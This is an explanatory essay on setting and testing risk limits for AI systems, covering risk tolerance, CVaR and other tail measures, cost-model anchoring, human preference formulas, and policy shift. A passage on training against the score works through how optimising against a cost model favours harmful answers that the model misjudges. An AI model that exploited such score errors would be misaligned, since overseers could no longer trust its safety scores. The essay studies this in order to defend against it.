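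Limits are also useful when one person gains from a risk and another bears most of the loss. Suppose that, of the 97 points lost in a collision, the van's owner loses 8 for a dented bumper and the farmer loses 89 for the sheep. Counting only their own loss, the owner would accept a risk of up to 2 / (2 + 8) = 20%, ten times the cutoff that counts both losses. A system that learned its cutoff from the owner's driving would probably learn the 20%.

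Making the owner pay for the sheep would bring the cutoff back to 2%. But some losses, such as a death, are too large or permanent to compensate. The cost-ratio rule also allows more risk to the farmer whenever the owner has more to gain. If the field saved the owner 97 points instead of 2, the cutoff would rise to 50%, although the farmer's loss would be the same. Anyone who thinks the owner's convenience can't justify such a risk to someone else needs a limit that doesn't depend on the owner's gain. The owner can still use the cost-ratio rule for any risk below that limit.

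### Who sets the number

The person who demonstrates a task is an obvious candidate to set the costs of error, because the system is meant to serve that person. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) ask whose attitude to risk should guide an AI agent, meaning a system that carries out complex actions with little supervision. In one model, the agent is a proxy that represents its user and should copy the user's attitude to risk. In the other, it is an off-the-shelf tool for achieving good outcomes, and its developers should set or tightly restrict its attitude to risk.

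They compare these models with human professionals. A personal assistant works out with the client how much risk to take, while lawyers also follow their profession's standards. The appropriate model depends on the stakes, whether the people involved have chosen the relationship, and how it affects others. By this reasoning, the van's owner could decide how much delay to risk on a delivery, but not how much danger to create for children on the road.

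Even for personal choices, the costs of error may not determine what someone wants. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two people, Nate and Kate, who both value dinner at a popular restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. Both think they have a 50% chance of a table at the popular restaurant and are certain of one at the other. Nate takes the chance, but Kate prefers the certain table. Under the cost-ratio rule, both should try the popular restaurant. A system that assumed Kate was maximizing her average result would wrongly infer that she values the popular restaurant less than twice as much as the mediocre one.

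Asking people directly also has problems. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that hypothetical choices don't predict actual ones and that different ways of measuring attitudes to risk give inconsistent results. Laidlaw and Russell prefer observed decisions because people may judge a described risk differently from one they have experienced.

Developers have reasons to limit what users can choose. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that reckless agents could expose developers to legal liability and damage their reputations, and that it may be unclear who is responsible for the harm they cause. But developers also profit from releasing a system, so they may accept more risk than the people it affects would.

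Few developers have stated a numerical risk tolerance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The policies cover catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, and only Meta, OpenAI and xAI scored above 10%.

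Some companies describe the harm they want to prevent without giving an acceptable probability. xAI set its misuse threshold at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI considers harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each is a risk limit, τ, on the size of a harm, but nobody can calculate a cutoff from it without a maximum probability. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms.

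No company documented how it set its tolerance, and almost all scored zero on seeking outside guidance or public input. Stelling and colleagues scored only the published documents, so a company may have clearer limits internally, or may not follow the ones it publishes. The scores also involve judgment, and SaferAI, the researchers' organization, had helped G42, one of the 12 companies, write its policy.

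Some argue that a company without a stated risk tolerance still sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders have trouble examining it. A stated tolerance would also make it obvious when a company weakened its standards. Laws have begun to rely on companies' own safety policies. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish theirs and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own policy. But the developer still writes the policy, and a vague tolerance is harder to violate than a precise one.

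In their 1981 book *Acceptable Risk*, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues argued that people accept options, each with its own risks, benefits and alternatives, rather than risks in isolation, so no single number can define acceptable risk for everything. The cutoff in the cost-ratio rule also depends on the alternatives. If a harm costs 180 points, the risky action gains 10 and the safe action gains 1, the cutoff is 9 / 180, or 5%. If a new safe action gains 7, the cutoff falls to 3 / 180, or 1.7%, although the risky action hasn't changed.

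Fischhoff and colleagues compared three ways to set a standard: relying on experts' judgment, using the risks society already tolerates as a guide, and formally weighing costs and benefits. Thomas and colleagues used existing risk to set the limit for their diabetes simulation. But people may tolerate a risk only because they have had no say in it. When Fischhoff and other colleagues asked 76 people about 30 activities and technologies in a 1978 study, they generally considered the existing risks too high.

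Experts can estimate how likely a harm is and what it would take to reduce it, but Fischhoff and colleagues argued that weighing that harm against the benefits is a question of values, on which experts have no special authority. For the van, engineers could estimate the chance of a collision, the owner could choose how much delay to accept, and the people who use the road could set the maximum risk of injury.

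## Average harm or rare severe harm

Whoever sets a maximum risk must also decide which aspect of the harm to limit. Suppose system A causes 1 point of harm in 5% of cases, system B causes 50 points in 0.1% of cases, and neither causes any other harm. In 10,000 cases, A would cause about 500 small harms and B about 10 severe ones, but both average 0.05 points of harm per case.

### Three measures of the same two systems

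Value-at-risk at q = 99% is 1 for A but 0 for B, because B is harmless in 99.9% of cases.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at 99% is the average harm in the worst 1% of cases, here the worst 100 of 10,000. For A, each of the worst 100 cases has a harm of 1, so CVaR is 1. For B, 10 of the worst 100 have a harm of 50 and the other 90 have none, so CVaR is 5.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
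| Average | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Value-at-risk at 99% | 1 | 0 |
| CVaR at 95% | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR at 99% | 1 | 5 |
| CVaR at 99.95% | 1 | 50 |

The two systems have the same average harm, but B looks safer by value-at-risk at 99%, while A looks safer by CVaR at 99%. The quantile level also matters, since the two systems have the same CVaR at 95%.

*Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) gives a standard formula for CVaR:

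CVaR = the lowest value, over all η, of [η + average of max(0, harm − η) / (1 − q)]

The best η is the value-at-risk. For B at 99%, setting η to 0 gives 0.05 / 0.01 = 5, while setting it to 10 gives 10 + 0.04 / 0.01 = 14.

If harm can't be negative, CVaR is never below the average and never above the average divided by 1 − q. A limit of 0.05 on the average therefore allows a CVaR of up to 5 at 99%, which is B's CVaR. A limit of 1 on CVaR allows an average of up to 1, so a system that caused 1 point of harm in every case would meet it. Reducing A's failures from 5% of cases to 2% also wouldn't change its CVaR.

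### Measures that use the whole distribution

A spectral risk measure counts every case but can give more weight to the worse ones. Let Q(p) be the harm that is not exceeded in a share p of cases. Then:

spectral risk = ∫ w(p) × Q(p) dp, for p from 0 to 1

The weight w is never negative, never falls as p rises, and averages 1. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) lists several choices of w. A constant weight of 1 gives the average. CVaR at 99% has a weight of 0 for the best 99% of cases and 100 for the worst 1%. Value-at-risk isn't a spectral measure, because it puts all its weight on one point and none on anything worse.

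A weight of 2p rises steadily from 0 to 2. It gives A a risk of 0.0975 and B a risk of 0.09995, so B's risk is only 2.5% higher. The worst case gets just twice the average weight, so a designer who wants strong protection against rare harms needs a much steeper curve.

First-order stochastic dominance compares two systems without choosing any weights. System X is at least as safe as system Y if:

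Q_X(p) ≤ Q_Y(p) for every p

This means that X exceeds any given level of harm no more often than Y does. X is then at least as safe as Y by all the measures above. But many pairs of systems can't be ranked this way. A and B can't, for example, because A causes harm more often, but only B ever causes more than 1 point of harm.

Second-order dominance is a weaker test, requiring only that X's CVaR be no higher than Y's at every quantile level. A passes this test against B because their CVaRs are equal up to the 95% level and A's is lower above that. A is therefore at least as safe as B under every spectral measure.

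If B fails half as often, its average harm falls to 0.025, half of A's, but its CVaR at 99% is 2.5, still more than twice A's. Someone who limits the average would then choose B, while someone who limits CVaR at 99% would choose A.

### Tail objectives in preference learning

In *RA-PbRL*, Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues (2024) proved regret bounds for learning from comparisons when the goal is to do well in bad cases. They point out that reducing average harmfulness may not help if a response harms only a minority of users. In each round, their algorithm runs two policies and a person says which run was better. The algorithm then updates its estimates of the reward and of how the environment behaves.

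The static objective applies a risk measure, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), to the total reward of a run. The nested objective applies the measure at every step, working backward from the end.

Suppose the van crosses two junctions and has a 10% chance of losing 10 points at each. The average loss is 2. Under the static objective with q = 90%, the worst tenth of runs consists of the 1% that lose 20 points and another 9% that lose 10, so CVaR is 11. The nested objective counts only the worst tenth of outcomes at each junction, which gives 20. With ten junctions it would give 100, although the chance of losing that many points is one in 10 billion.

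The nested objective is easier to compute than the static one but harder to interpret. Under the static objective, the best action may depend on what has already happened in the run. An unlucky van is already in the worst tenth, so every further point it loses counts, while a lucky van may be able to lose several points without affecting the objective.

Regret is the shortfall from the best achievable value of the chosen objective. For both objectives, Zhao and colleagues prove that total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round approaches zero. For CVaR, the upper bound on regret for the static objective contains the factor 1 / (1 − q), which is 100 at q = 99%. Since regret per round falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, offsetting that factor takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. The number actually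 needed may be smaller, because their lower bound on regret for the static objective doesn't contain this factor. They acknowledge the gap between the two bounds.

The nested bound also depends on the rarest situation that any policy can reach. This dependence is unavoidable in some cases, because a system can't learn about a dangerous situation it almost never encounters.

Tail objectives also magnify errors in the human data. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) notes that CVaR can multiply the weight of the worst runs by 1 / (1 − q). If a reward model misses 50 points of harm per run in 0.1% of runs, the average is wrong by 0.05, but CVaR at 99% may be wrong by 5. The paper gives a regret bound for cases where an adversary has reversed a limited number of people's answers.

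None of these bounds lets a user set a maximum harm. Regret measures how much worse a system does than the best policy, so a system can have no regret and still be dangerous if even the best policy causes severe harm in its worst 1% of cases.

### Limiting the tail of an existing model

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, let the user set a limit on CVaR without retraining the model. Their method extends the calibrated thresholds used for average error rates:

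1. Draw several answers to each calibration prompt. A machine model scores each answer for harm, and people rate the same answers.
2. For each possible cutoff on the machine score, keep the answers below it and record the worst human rating among them.
3. Estimate the CVaR of these ratings across prompts, and add a margin for sampling error.
4. Choose the loosest cutoff for which this upper bound is at most τ, provided that every stricter cutoff also passes.

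If cutoffs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 have upper bounds of 0.14, 0.24 and 0.37, a limit of 0.25 leads to a cutoff of 0.4, the highest whose bound is within the limit. In use, the system draws answers until one scores below 0.4. Poor machine scores mean more draws but don't weaken the guarantee.

The margin in step 3 is:

z × standard deviation of max(rating, value-at-risk) / [(1 − q) × √n]

Here n is the number of prompts, and z is 1.645 for δ = 5%. If the ratings followed a normal distribution, the margin for CVaR at 99% would be about 4.6 times the margin for the average, so estimating CVaR as precisely as the average would take about 21 times as many prompts.

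The proof for this margin holds only as the number of prompts grows without limit, although Chen and colleagues promise a guarantee for finite samples in their introduction. They also test two more cautious bounds that do hold for finite samples. The simpler one replaces each quantile with the quantile at a level √(log(2/δ) / 2n) higher. With δ = 5% and n = 6,000 prompts, the level rises by 1.75 percentage points. A bound on CVaR at 99% would then equal the worst possible rating, regardless of the data. The bound can fall below that only with at least 18,445 prompts.

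The experiments used 10,000 prompts, 60% of them for calibration, and quantile levels of 50%, 75% and 90%. All three bounds kept the measured CVaR within the limits on average, and the large-sample bound needed the fewest extra answers. But an existing toxicity model stood in for human raters, and a version of it retrained on biased data supplied the machine scores. The results therefore support the statistics, but they don't show how well the method works with real human ratings. The method also needs direct ratings of harm, so developers who have only comparisons can't yet use it.

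### Training against the whole cost distribution

HC-RLHF, the earlier method from Chittepu and colleagues, limits average cost. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* presents Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which instead uses stochastic dominance to compare the new model's costs with those of a reference model. The reference model is the language model before this stage of training.

Full dominance is hard to enforce during training, so RAD requires a minimum total improvement instead:

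∫ w(p) × max(0, Q_reference(p) − Q_new(p)) dp ≥ κ

The formula counts only the quantiles where the new model is better. Suppose the reference model always has a cost of 0, and the new model has a cost of −12 on 99% of answers and +200 on the other 1%. With equal weights, the new model's improvement is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88, so it passes a requirement of κ = 10. With the weights for CVaR at 90%, the improvement is 10.8, and it passes again. But the average cost of its worst 10% of answers is 9.2, compared with 0 for the reference.

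Chittepu and colleagues state that their measure alone doesn't establish dominance. Their guarantee of lower risk holds only if the ignored part, where the new model is worse, is zero. They report that this part typically approaches zero during training, but don't prove that it will. A developer could avoid the problem by subtracting the ignored part, which turns the formula into an ordinary difference in spectral risk.

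The experiments compared Qwen2.5-3B models trained with seven weightings, κ = 10 and three random seeds against a Safe RLHF model trained with a limit of −10 on average cost. The cost model classified 55% of the reference model's answers as safe and 93% of Safe RLHF's. The table also shows results on HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, where GPT-4o mini judged which model's answer was less harmful.

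| RAD weighting | Answers judged safe | HarmBench wins against Safe RLHF | HarmBench losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Value-at-risk at 90% | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| CVaR at 90% | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Linear | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| Wang (a formula from insurance) | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% |
| Power | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| Exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

According to the paper, RAD consistently produces more safe answers than the baselines, but two of the seven weightings scored below Safe RLHF. On HarmBench, the advantage is clearest for the power and exponential weightings. For CVaR, the 3.7-point gap is smaller than the variation between seeds. The safe-answer scores came from the same cost model used in training, so the HarmBench results are more independent evidence.

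The CVaR version had a lower cost than Safe RLHF in its worst 10% of answers but a higher average cost. It also won fewer helpfulness comparisons, as scored by the reward model. The power and exponential versions were about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) report a better result with a different method in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*. They train a model to win comparisons against an opponent's answers, but replace its average win rate with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes. Results on safety improved, with no statistically significant drop in the overall win rate.

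The best balance may also differ between uses. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes giving a single model the desired risk level along with each prompt. A hospital could then ask for more caution than a general assistant needs, and the developer would not have to train and store a separate model for each use.

Training a model to avoid risk doesn't guarantee that it will. In *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) change a method that trains a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. By "risk" they mean drift from the reference model, which they penalize with a nested measure at each word or part of a word. In tests on film reviews and dialogues, their models drifted less and mostly predicted people's preferences at least as well. But the method doesn't set a limit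 on harm or an error allowance.

RAD has no final safety test either, although a developer could add one for CVaR, like the HC-RLHF test for average cost.

### The price of testing for rare harms

Such a test needs a lot of data. A failure that occurs in 0.1% of cases has a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of not appearing in 1,000 independent cases. Developers who tested that many cases would see about 50 of A's failures but could easily see none of B's, which would make B look safe.

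Setting a limit on average harm also takes many cases when most of the harm comes from rare failures rather than common ones. Estimating A's average harm with a standard error of 20% takes 475 cases, while estimating B's takes about 25,000.

If developers know the largest possible harm, they can calculate how many harmless cases they need to show that a limit on CVaR holds. Suppose the maximum harm is 50 points and the limit on CVaR at 99% is 1. The limit holds if harm occurs in at most 0.02% of cases, since 0.0002 × 50 / 0.01 = 1. To show this with δ = 5%, developers need 14,978 independent cases without any harm. If they don't know the maximum, they can't establish a limit on either CVaR or the average from any number of harmless cases, because a failure too rare to appear in those cases could be arbitrarily severe.

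Developers who deliberately search for failures may find a dangerous behaviour, but the search doesn't show how often it will occur in ordinary use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes extrapolation, because testing a model on billions of queries before release is impractical. Its method takes the highest probability of an unwanted behaviour among the tested queries and uses the statistics of extreme values to predict how that maximum will rise with more queries. The paper suggests checking whether the test set captures the tail of the distribution and adding estimates of uncertainty. Such a forecast could justify delaying a release, but it isn't a guarantee, because the trend may change beyond the tested range.

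### The argument over averages

If A and B each handle 100,000 cases a day, each causes about 5,000 points of harm a day on average. At this scale, most of the difference between the systems disappears if the cases are independent. In the worst 1% of days, A would then cause about 5,200 points and B about 6,400, so an operator who can pay for the damage has little reason to prefer A.

Averaging harm also fits expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice. If people think each of B's failures is worse than 50 small harms, they can raise its score from 50 to 200, which raises B's average to 0.2. On this view, the score for a severe harm should already reflect how bad it is, so giving it extra weight afterward counts its severity twice.

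That argument requires reliable scores, and comparisons provide little information about the size of large differences. But CVaR depends on the same scores. If a cost model gave B's failures 5 points instead of 50, B's CVaR at 99% would fall to 0.5 and B would look safer than A. When scores for severe harm are unreliable, a limit on how often severe harm happens may be better than either measure because it doesn't depend on those scores.

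The strongest reason to limit rare severe harms is that some, such as a death, are irreversible. Most people also encounter a system too few times for good and bad outcomes to balance out, so a low average harm does not help a patient whom a robot drops.

Failures may also happen together. Suppose B's failures all come from one flaw that has a 0.1% chance each day of affecting all 100,000 cases at once. B's average harm is still 5,000 points a day, but on the day of the failure it would cause 5 million. An operator who could easily handle 100 failures a day might not survive 100,000 at once. Copies of the same model can share a flaw, so this is a realistic concern for language models.

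### Evidence for choosing a limit

Past incidents can show whether a few events cause most of the harm. If the worst 1% of van accidents account for 80% of the total damage, a limit on the tail addresses most of the damage. If nearly all the damage is scratches, a limit on the average is more useful and easier to test.

Operators can also check whether failures are independent. With 100,000 independent cases a day, B should fail about 100 times, usually between 80 and 120. If most days have no failures and a few have thousands, the failures probably share a cause. The operator should then limit the total harm per day, because the average harm per case would not show the danger.

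It also matters whether a case is a conversation or a user. If each of A's small harms falls on a different user, the harm per user stays small, but if the same 5% of users are harmed in every conversation, one of them who has 1,000 conversations suffers 1,000 points of harm. Limiting the tail of individual conversations would not limit this total, so the operator should add up the harm to each user before calculating CVaR.

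Many uses need both limits. A hospital could require an average harm of at most 0.05 and a 99% CVaR of at most 1. B would meet only the first limit, and a robot that caused 1 point of harm to every patient would meet only the second. If the hospital can't collect enough cases to test the CVaR limit, it can have staff supervise every lift or use the robot only for tasks where the worst possible harm is small.

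## Whether a bound holds when the measure of harm is wrong or conditions change

A hospital that limits both average harm and harm in the worst 1% of cases needs a number for the harm in each case. If a cost model supplies that number, a valid test shows only that the model's scores are low enough. Patients are safer only if the scores match real harm and continue to match it after training changes the AI's policy and the AI is used in new situations.

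### The missing zero

Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model on comparisons alone, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two costs. Let C(x, A) be the cost of answer A to prompt x. If developers add any number b(x) to the cost of every answer to prompt x, the difference between two answers stays the same:

(C(x, A) + b(x)) − (C(x, B) + b(x)) = C(x, A) − C(x, B)

The new costs predict people's choices exactly as well as the old ones, so no number of comparisons can determine b(x). But the average cost changes. In an earlier example, a language model with an average cost of −0.30 met the limit of 0. Adding 0.50 to every cost would give the same model an average of +0.20, which is over the limit. "Average cost at most 0" therefore has no fixed meaning until something other than comparisons sets the zero.

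If the shift b(x) were the same for every prompt, developers could correct for it by moving the limit. A shift that varies between prompts is worse, especially for CVaR. If b(x) is 20 for medical prompts and 0 for prompts about weapons, the worst 1% of scores may all come from medical prompts, however dangerous the answers about weapons are.

Safe RLHF sets the zero with its safe and unsafe labels. Dai and colleagues add a term to the training loss for each one:

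extra loss = log(1 + e^(−s × C)), where s is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one

They explain this as a comparison with an imaginary answer that has a cost of 0, exactly on the border between safe and unsafe. Suppose a harmless answer has a cost of −2, so its extra loss is 0.13. Adding 3 points to the cost of every answer to that prompt would raise this answer's cost to +1 and its extra loss to 1.31, so training now discourages the shift.

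A cost limit of 0 is weak. If the cost model fits the labels well, there is a 50% chance that people will mark an answer with a cost of 0 as harmful. The chance is still 43% at a cost of −0.30, and it falls to 1% at about −4.6.

HC-RLHF leaves out these terms, which Chittepu and colleagues describe as artificially inflating the costs of harmful answers and deflating those of harmless ones. Their experiments used the same unanchored cost model for both HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF. They tested limits from 0 to −12, but the comparisons don't determine where zero falls on that scale. The same problem affects their finding that the cost model classified 97% to 99% of HC-RLHF's answers as safe.

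The theorem is still correct because it concerns the average learned cost. Some comparisons between the two methods also remain valid. If both models answer the same prompts, b(x) cancels when one average is subtracted from the other, so a lower average cost still means less harm as the cost model measures it.

Dai and colleagues found both kinds of data useful. Without the labels and without updates to the penalty weight, their method reduces to a fixed penalty. Harmlessness improved much less when they used a safety classifier's score as the cost instead of the full cost model.

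### When people don't choose as the formula assumes

An anchor fixes the scale's zero, but the rest of the scale still depends on how people choose. Random mistakes do limited damage if they are rare enough, as in the tests by Trinh and colleagues. A consistent difference between people's choices and the formula is harder to correct, because more data from the same people contain the same difference.

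The usual formula assumes that people compare the total reward or harm in each clip. As the car example showed, people often seem to judge the quality of the decisions instead, which Knox and colleagues model as regret. They prove that if people follow the regret model, unlimited comparisons are enough to recover a reward with the same best policies as the person's own. The total-reward formula has no such guarantee when choices contain no noise, when runs from the same state can differ in length, or when each clip is a single step.

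*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) argues that the total-reward formula is rarely accurate. For it to be accurate, people would have to ignore how good the situation was at the start and end of the clip, and any luck in between.

A limit on harm needs a measure of the actual harm, but people's preferences may instead reflect how well the robot chose. Suppose someone compares two clips of a hospital robot lifting patients. In the first, the patient has an injury that makes every lift painful, and the robot uses the gentlest lift, which causes 5 points of harm. In the second, with a different patient, the robot causes 3 points of harm that it could have avoided. If the person judges the robot's decisions, they will fairly say the second clip is worse, because the first has no regret (the robot had no better option). A cost model that treats this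 answer as a comparison of harm will learn that 3 points are worse than 5.

Most language model training uses a single answer to a prompt, where the two formulas largely agree. The difference matters more for robots and for systems that take many steps.

If the formula doesn't describe how people answer, developers could try to change how they answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this with a delivery task on a grid. They taught all participants the same scoring rules, then changed the information, training or question that some of them received. In the table, "better policies" means that rewards learned from a group's answers led to near-optimal policies more often than rewards learned from the control group's answers.

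| Change | Intended basis for choices | People (changed / control) | Closer to the intended formula | Better policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display each clip's total reward | Total reward | 39 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Display each clip's regret | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Train people on the same task | Total reward | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Train people on the same task | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
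| Train people, then switch tasks | Total reward | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Train people, then switch tasks | Regret | 10 / 10 | No clear difference | Yes |
| Ask which path has "better immediate outcomes" | Total reward | 9 / 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Yes |
| Ask which path reflects "better decision-making" | Regret | 9 / 9 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |

Changing the question shifted people's choices by a relatively small amount, even though they all knew the same scoring rules. In a version of the task with random events and 10 people in each group, neither new question moved choices significantly towards its intended formula, and one moved them significantly towards a formula it wasn't meant to encourage. The groups were small and the task was simple, so these results don't show how much a cost model for a chatbot depends on wording. They suggest that developers should test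 the question before relying on the scores.

Training people to compare total reward brought their choices closer to what the formula predicts, but the policies learned from those choices were worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the worse policies to the formula's inability to identify the reward. A cost model can therefore predict people's answers well and still be a poor guide to what they want.

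People's choices also depend on what they think the system can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. Suppose the cliff road returns 48 points, the inland road returns 40, and falling off the cliff returns −51. The cliff road is better only if the car falls on fewer than about 8% of trips. Someone who expects perfect driving will prefer the cliff road. If the trained car falls on 10% of trips, it will average about 38 points there, less than the 40 it would have earned inland.

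Dandekar and colleagues change the regret formula so that it uses the driving the person expects instead of perfect driving. They define the ideal belief as one whose resulting choices lead to the best policy after training. The error in a person's belief is then:

disagreement = |value of the action under the ideal belief − value under the person's belief|

Their theorem bounds how much return the trained policy can lose because of this disagreement. It starts with a person who is wrong about one action in one situation and covers comparisons of single steps. But they treat the ideal belief as a theoretical reference point and don't propose to estimate it, so developers can't use the theorem to calculate the possible loss from their own labellers' beliefs.

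Dandekar and colleagues found that priming people with different ideas of an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. In simulations, the best policies usually came from beliefs about those abilities that were close to the ideal, and assuming perfect behaviour was often worse. Telling labellers how often the current system fails may therefore help, but their labels will become outdated as the system changes.

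### Training against the score

A cost model can give an answer a low score because the answer is harmless or because the model is wrong about it. Training a policy to lower this score favours both kinds of answer. A low average error on the original answers doesn't prevent this, for the same reason that it doesn't guarantee low regret.

Suppose 99% of a language model's answers have true costs that are normally distributed around 0, with a standard deviation of 2, and the cost model scores them correctly. The other 1% have a true cost of 10 but are worded so politely that the cost model scores them −8. The system draws N answers and returns the one with the lowest score.

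| N | Average score | Average true cost | Share of returned answers that the cost model misjudges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | 1% |
| 10 | −3.5 | −1.8 | 10% |
| 100 | −6.9 | +4.5 | 63% |

With 10 draws, both the score and the true cost are lower than before. With 100, the score falls further, but the answers are far more harmful than the original ones. The 100-draw system would still easily pass a safety test with a limit of 0 that used the same cost model. Testing on held-out prompts wouldn't help, because the cost model would underestimate the harm there too.

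Experiments on language models show parts of this pattern. For example, Huang and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the number of draws grew. Results published by Chittepu and colleagues in 2025 allow a rough comparison between a score used in training and an outside judge. For Qwen2.5-3B, their reward model scored HC-RLHF's answer as more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 92% of cases, counting only prompts where both answers were classified as safe. GPT-4, which had no role in training, chose HC-RLHF's answer on 57% of 100 prompts, with 14% ties. For LLaMA3.2-3B, the reward model favored HC-RLHF in 70% of cases and GPT-4 in 55%.

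The comparison suggests that the improvement was smaller than the training score indicated. Some of the gap has other causes, because the two measurements used different sets of prompts and the reward model's scoring doesn't allow ties. HC-RLHF still won by both measures. Both concern helpfulness, so the comparison doesn't show that harm increased.

The 2026 experiments with RAD are more relevant to harm. Of the seven weightings tested, CVaR scored as the safest on the training cost model and value-at-risk as the least safe. On HarmBench, however, value-at-risk beat Safe RLHF by 7.8 percentage points, while CVaR beat it by only 3.7. Differences between prompts and between training runs may explain part of this reversal. Still, developers who chose a weighting by its training score could easily have chosen the wrong one.

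Dai and colleagues reduced the problem by collecting new comparisons in each of their three rounds. From the second round, they also looked for prompts that made the current model fail. The cost model's accuracy at telling safe answers from unsafe ones fell from 96% in the first round to 85% in the second, probably in part because the new examples were harder. But people, rather than the cost model, judged the final answers, and they marked far fewer as harmful than before training. Using a learned score therefore does not make over-optimisation inevitable, and developers can reduce the risk.

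### Controlling the shift to a new policy

A new policy also acts in ways that the old policy rarely did, so data from the old policy may not show how harmful it is. Running the new policy would provide the missing data but might cause the harm that developers want to avoid. Prinster and colleagues use data from a trusted policy to decide how far a new one may depart from it. Their method, conformal policy control, works as follows:

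1. Run the trusted policy and record its actions and any harm.
2. Train a new policy by any method.
3. Choose a cap, β, and limit the new policy's probability for each action to β times the trusted policy's probability. Rescale the results so that they add up to 100%.
4. Estimate the harm of this capped policy by giving more weight to recorded actions that it would take more often. Add an allowance for the next case, as if it had the largest possible harm.
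5. Start with a very small β, which gives the trusted policy, and raise it until the estimate exceeds the risk limit. Use the last value that passed.

Suppose the van's trusted policy crosses a field on 10% of trips and takes a road on the rest. In 200 trips it crosses the field 20 times and hits a sheep 4 times, for a collision rate of 2%. A new policy crosses the field on 60% of trips, so each recorded crossing counts six times. The new policy's estimated collision rate is 4 × 6 / 200 = 12%, which is above the owner's limit of 5%.

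Without the allowance in step 4, the van could cross the field on 25% of trips, since a fifth of crossings end in a collision. With the allowance, it can cross on about 20%, which gives an expected collision rate of 4%. The owner learns this without running the new policy.

The method is conservative about actions the trusted policy has rarely taken. Such an action has few recorded outcomes and can carry a large weight, so the allowance for the next case quickly uses up the limit. The method also can't show that an unfamiliar road is safe unless the van sometimes takes it.

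The guarantee is:

average harm ≤ τ + max(τ, B − τ) × ε

Here B is the largest possible harm, and ε is the average relative change in β when one recorded case is replaced by another. If τ is 5%, B is 1 and ε is 2%, the guaranteed limit is 6.9%. The guarantee averages over the recorded data, so the rate for one particular set of data may be higher. It also requires:

- a trusted policy whose true average harm is already within the limit;
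- policies that each give some probability to every action the others may take;
- known probabilities for the actions of each policy;
- situations that come from the same source as before.

The exact weights are too hard to compute after several rounds of new policies, so Prinster and colleagues use an approximation.

In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial task resembling biological molecule design. Without control, the share of proposals that broke the task's rules quickly rose above 80%. Conformal policy control kept the share near the chosen limit while the proposals continued to improve. With limits above 60%, the results were slightly better than without control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. In another experiment, a system chose which data to learn from in three datasets. Conformal policy control kept violations within a 20%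 limit, and prediction errors still fell.

A violation in these experiments wasted an attempt or broke an artificial rule, so limits of 20% or 60% made sense. The researchers could also check every violation exactly. With a cost model, step 1 would record the model's scores instead of actual harm, and reweighting the data would not correct the errors in those scores. If the cost model scored every collision in a field as 0, the method would not limit how often the van crossed it.

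### When users and prompts change

Conditions can also change for reasons outside the policy. Chittepu and colleagues assume that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the training prompts. They warn that harmful prompts may become more common and that users may rephrase them to avoid detection.

Suppose 1% of prompts are attempts to get dangerous instructions, and responses to them have an average harm score of 10, while responses to all other prompts average −0.5. The overall average is about −0.40, well within a limit of 0. If such attempts rise to 5% of prompts, the average becomes about +0.03 and exceeds the limit, although the language model hasn't changed.

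Developers can allow for a change of known size. If at most a share d of prompts may be replaced by others, the average cost can rise by at most:

d × (highest possible cost − lowest possible cost)

In this example, four prompts in 100 have changed. If costs range from −10 to 10, the average cost could rise by up to 0.8, so a model that tested below −0.8 would still meet the limit. But no test before release can show how large d will be, and attackers have an incentive to make it large.

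Prinster and colleagues suggest using statistical monitoring to detect such changes and then recalibrating. Monitoring can detect a change only after some cases from the new conditions have arrived, so it can shorten a period of higher risk but not prevent it.

### What developers can restore, and at what cost

Defenders of safety tests can accept these objections and reply that the test doesn't need a learned score. If people label the final policy's answers, the guarantee no longer depends on the cost model's zero point, the Bradley–Terry formula or the errors that training has exploited. Developers can use the cost model for training and keep the human labels for the test.

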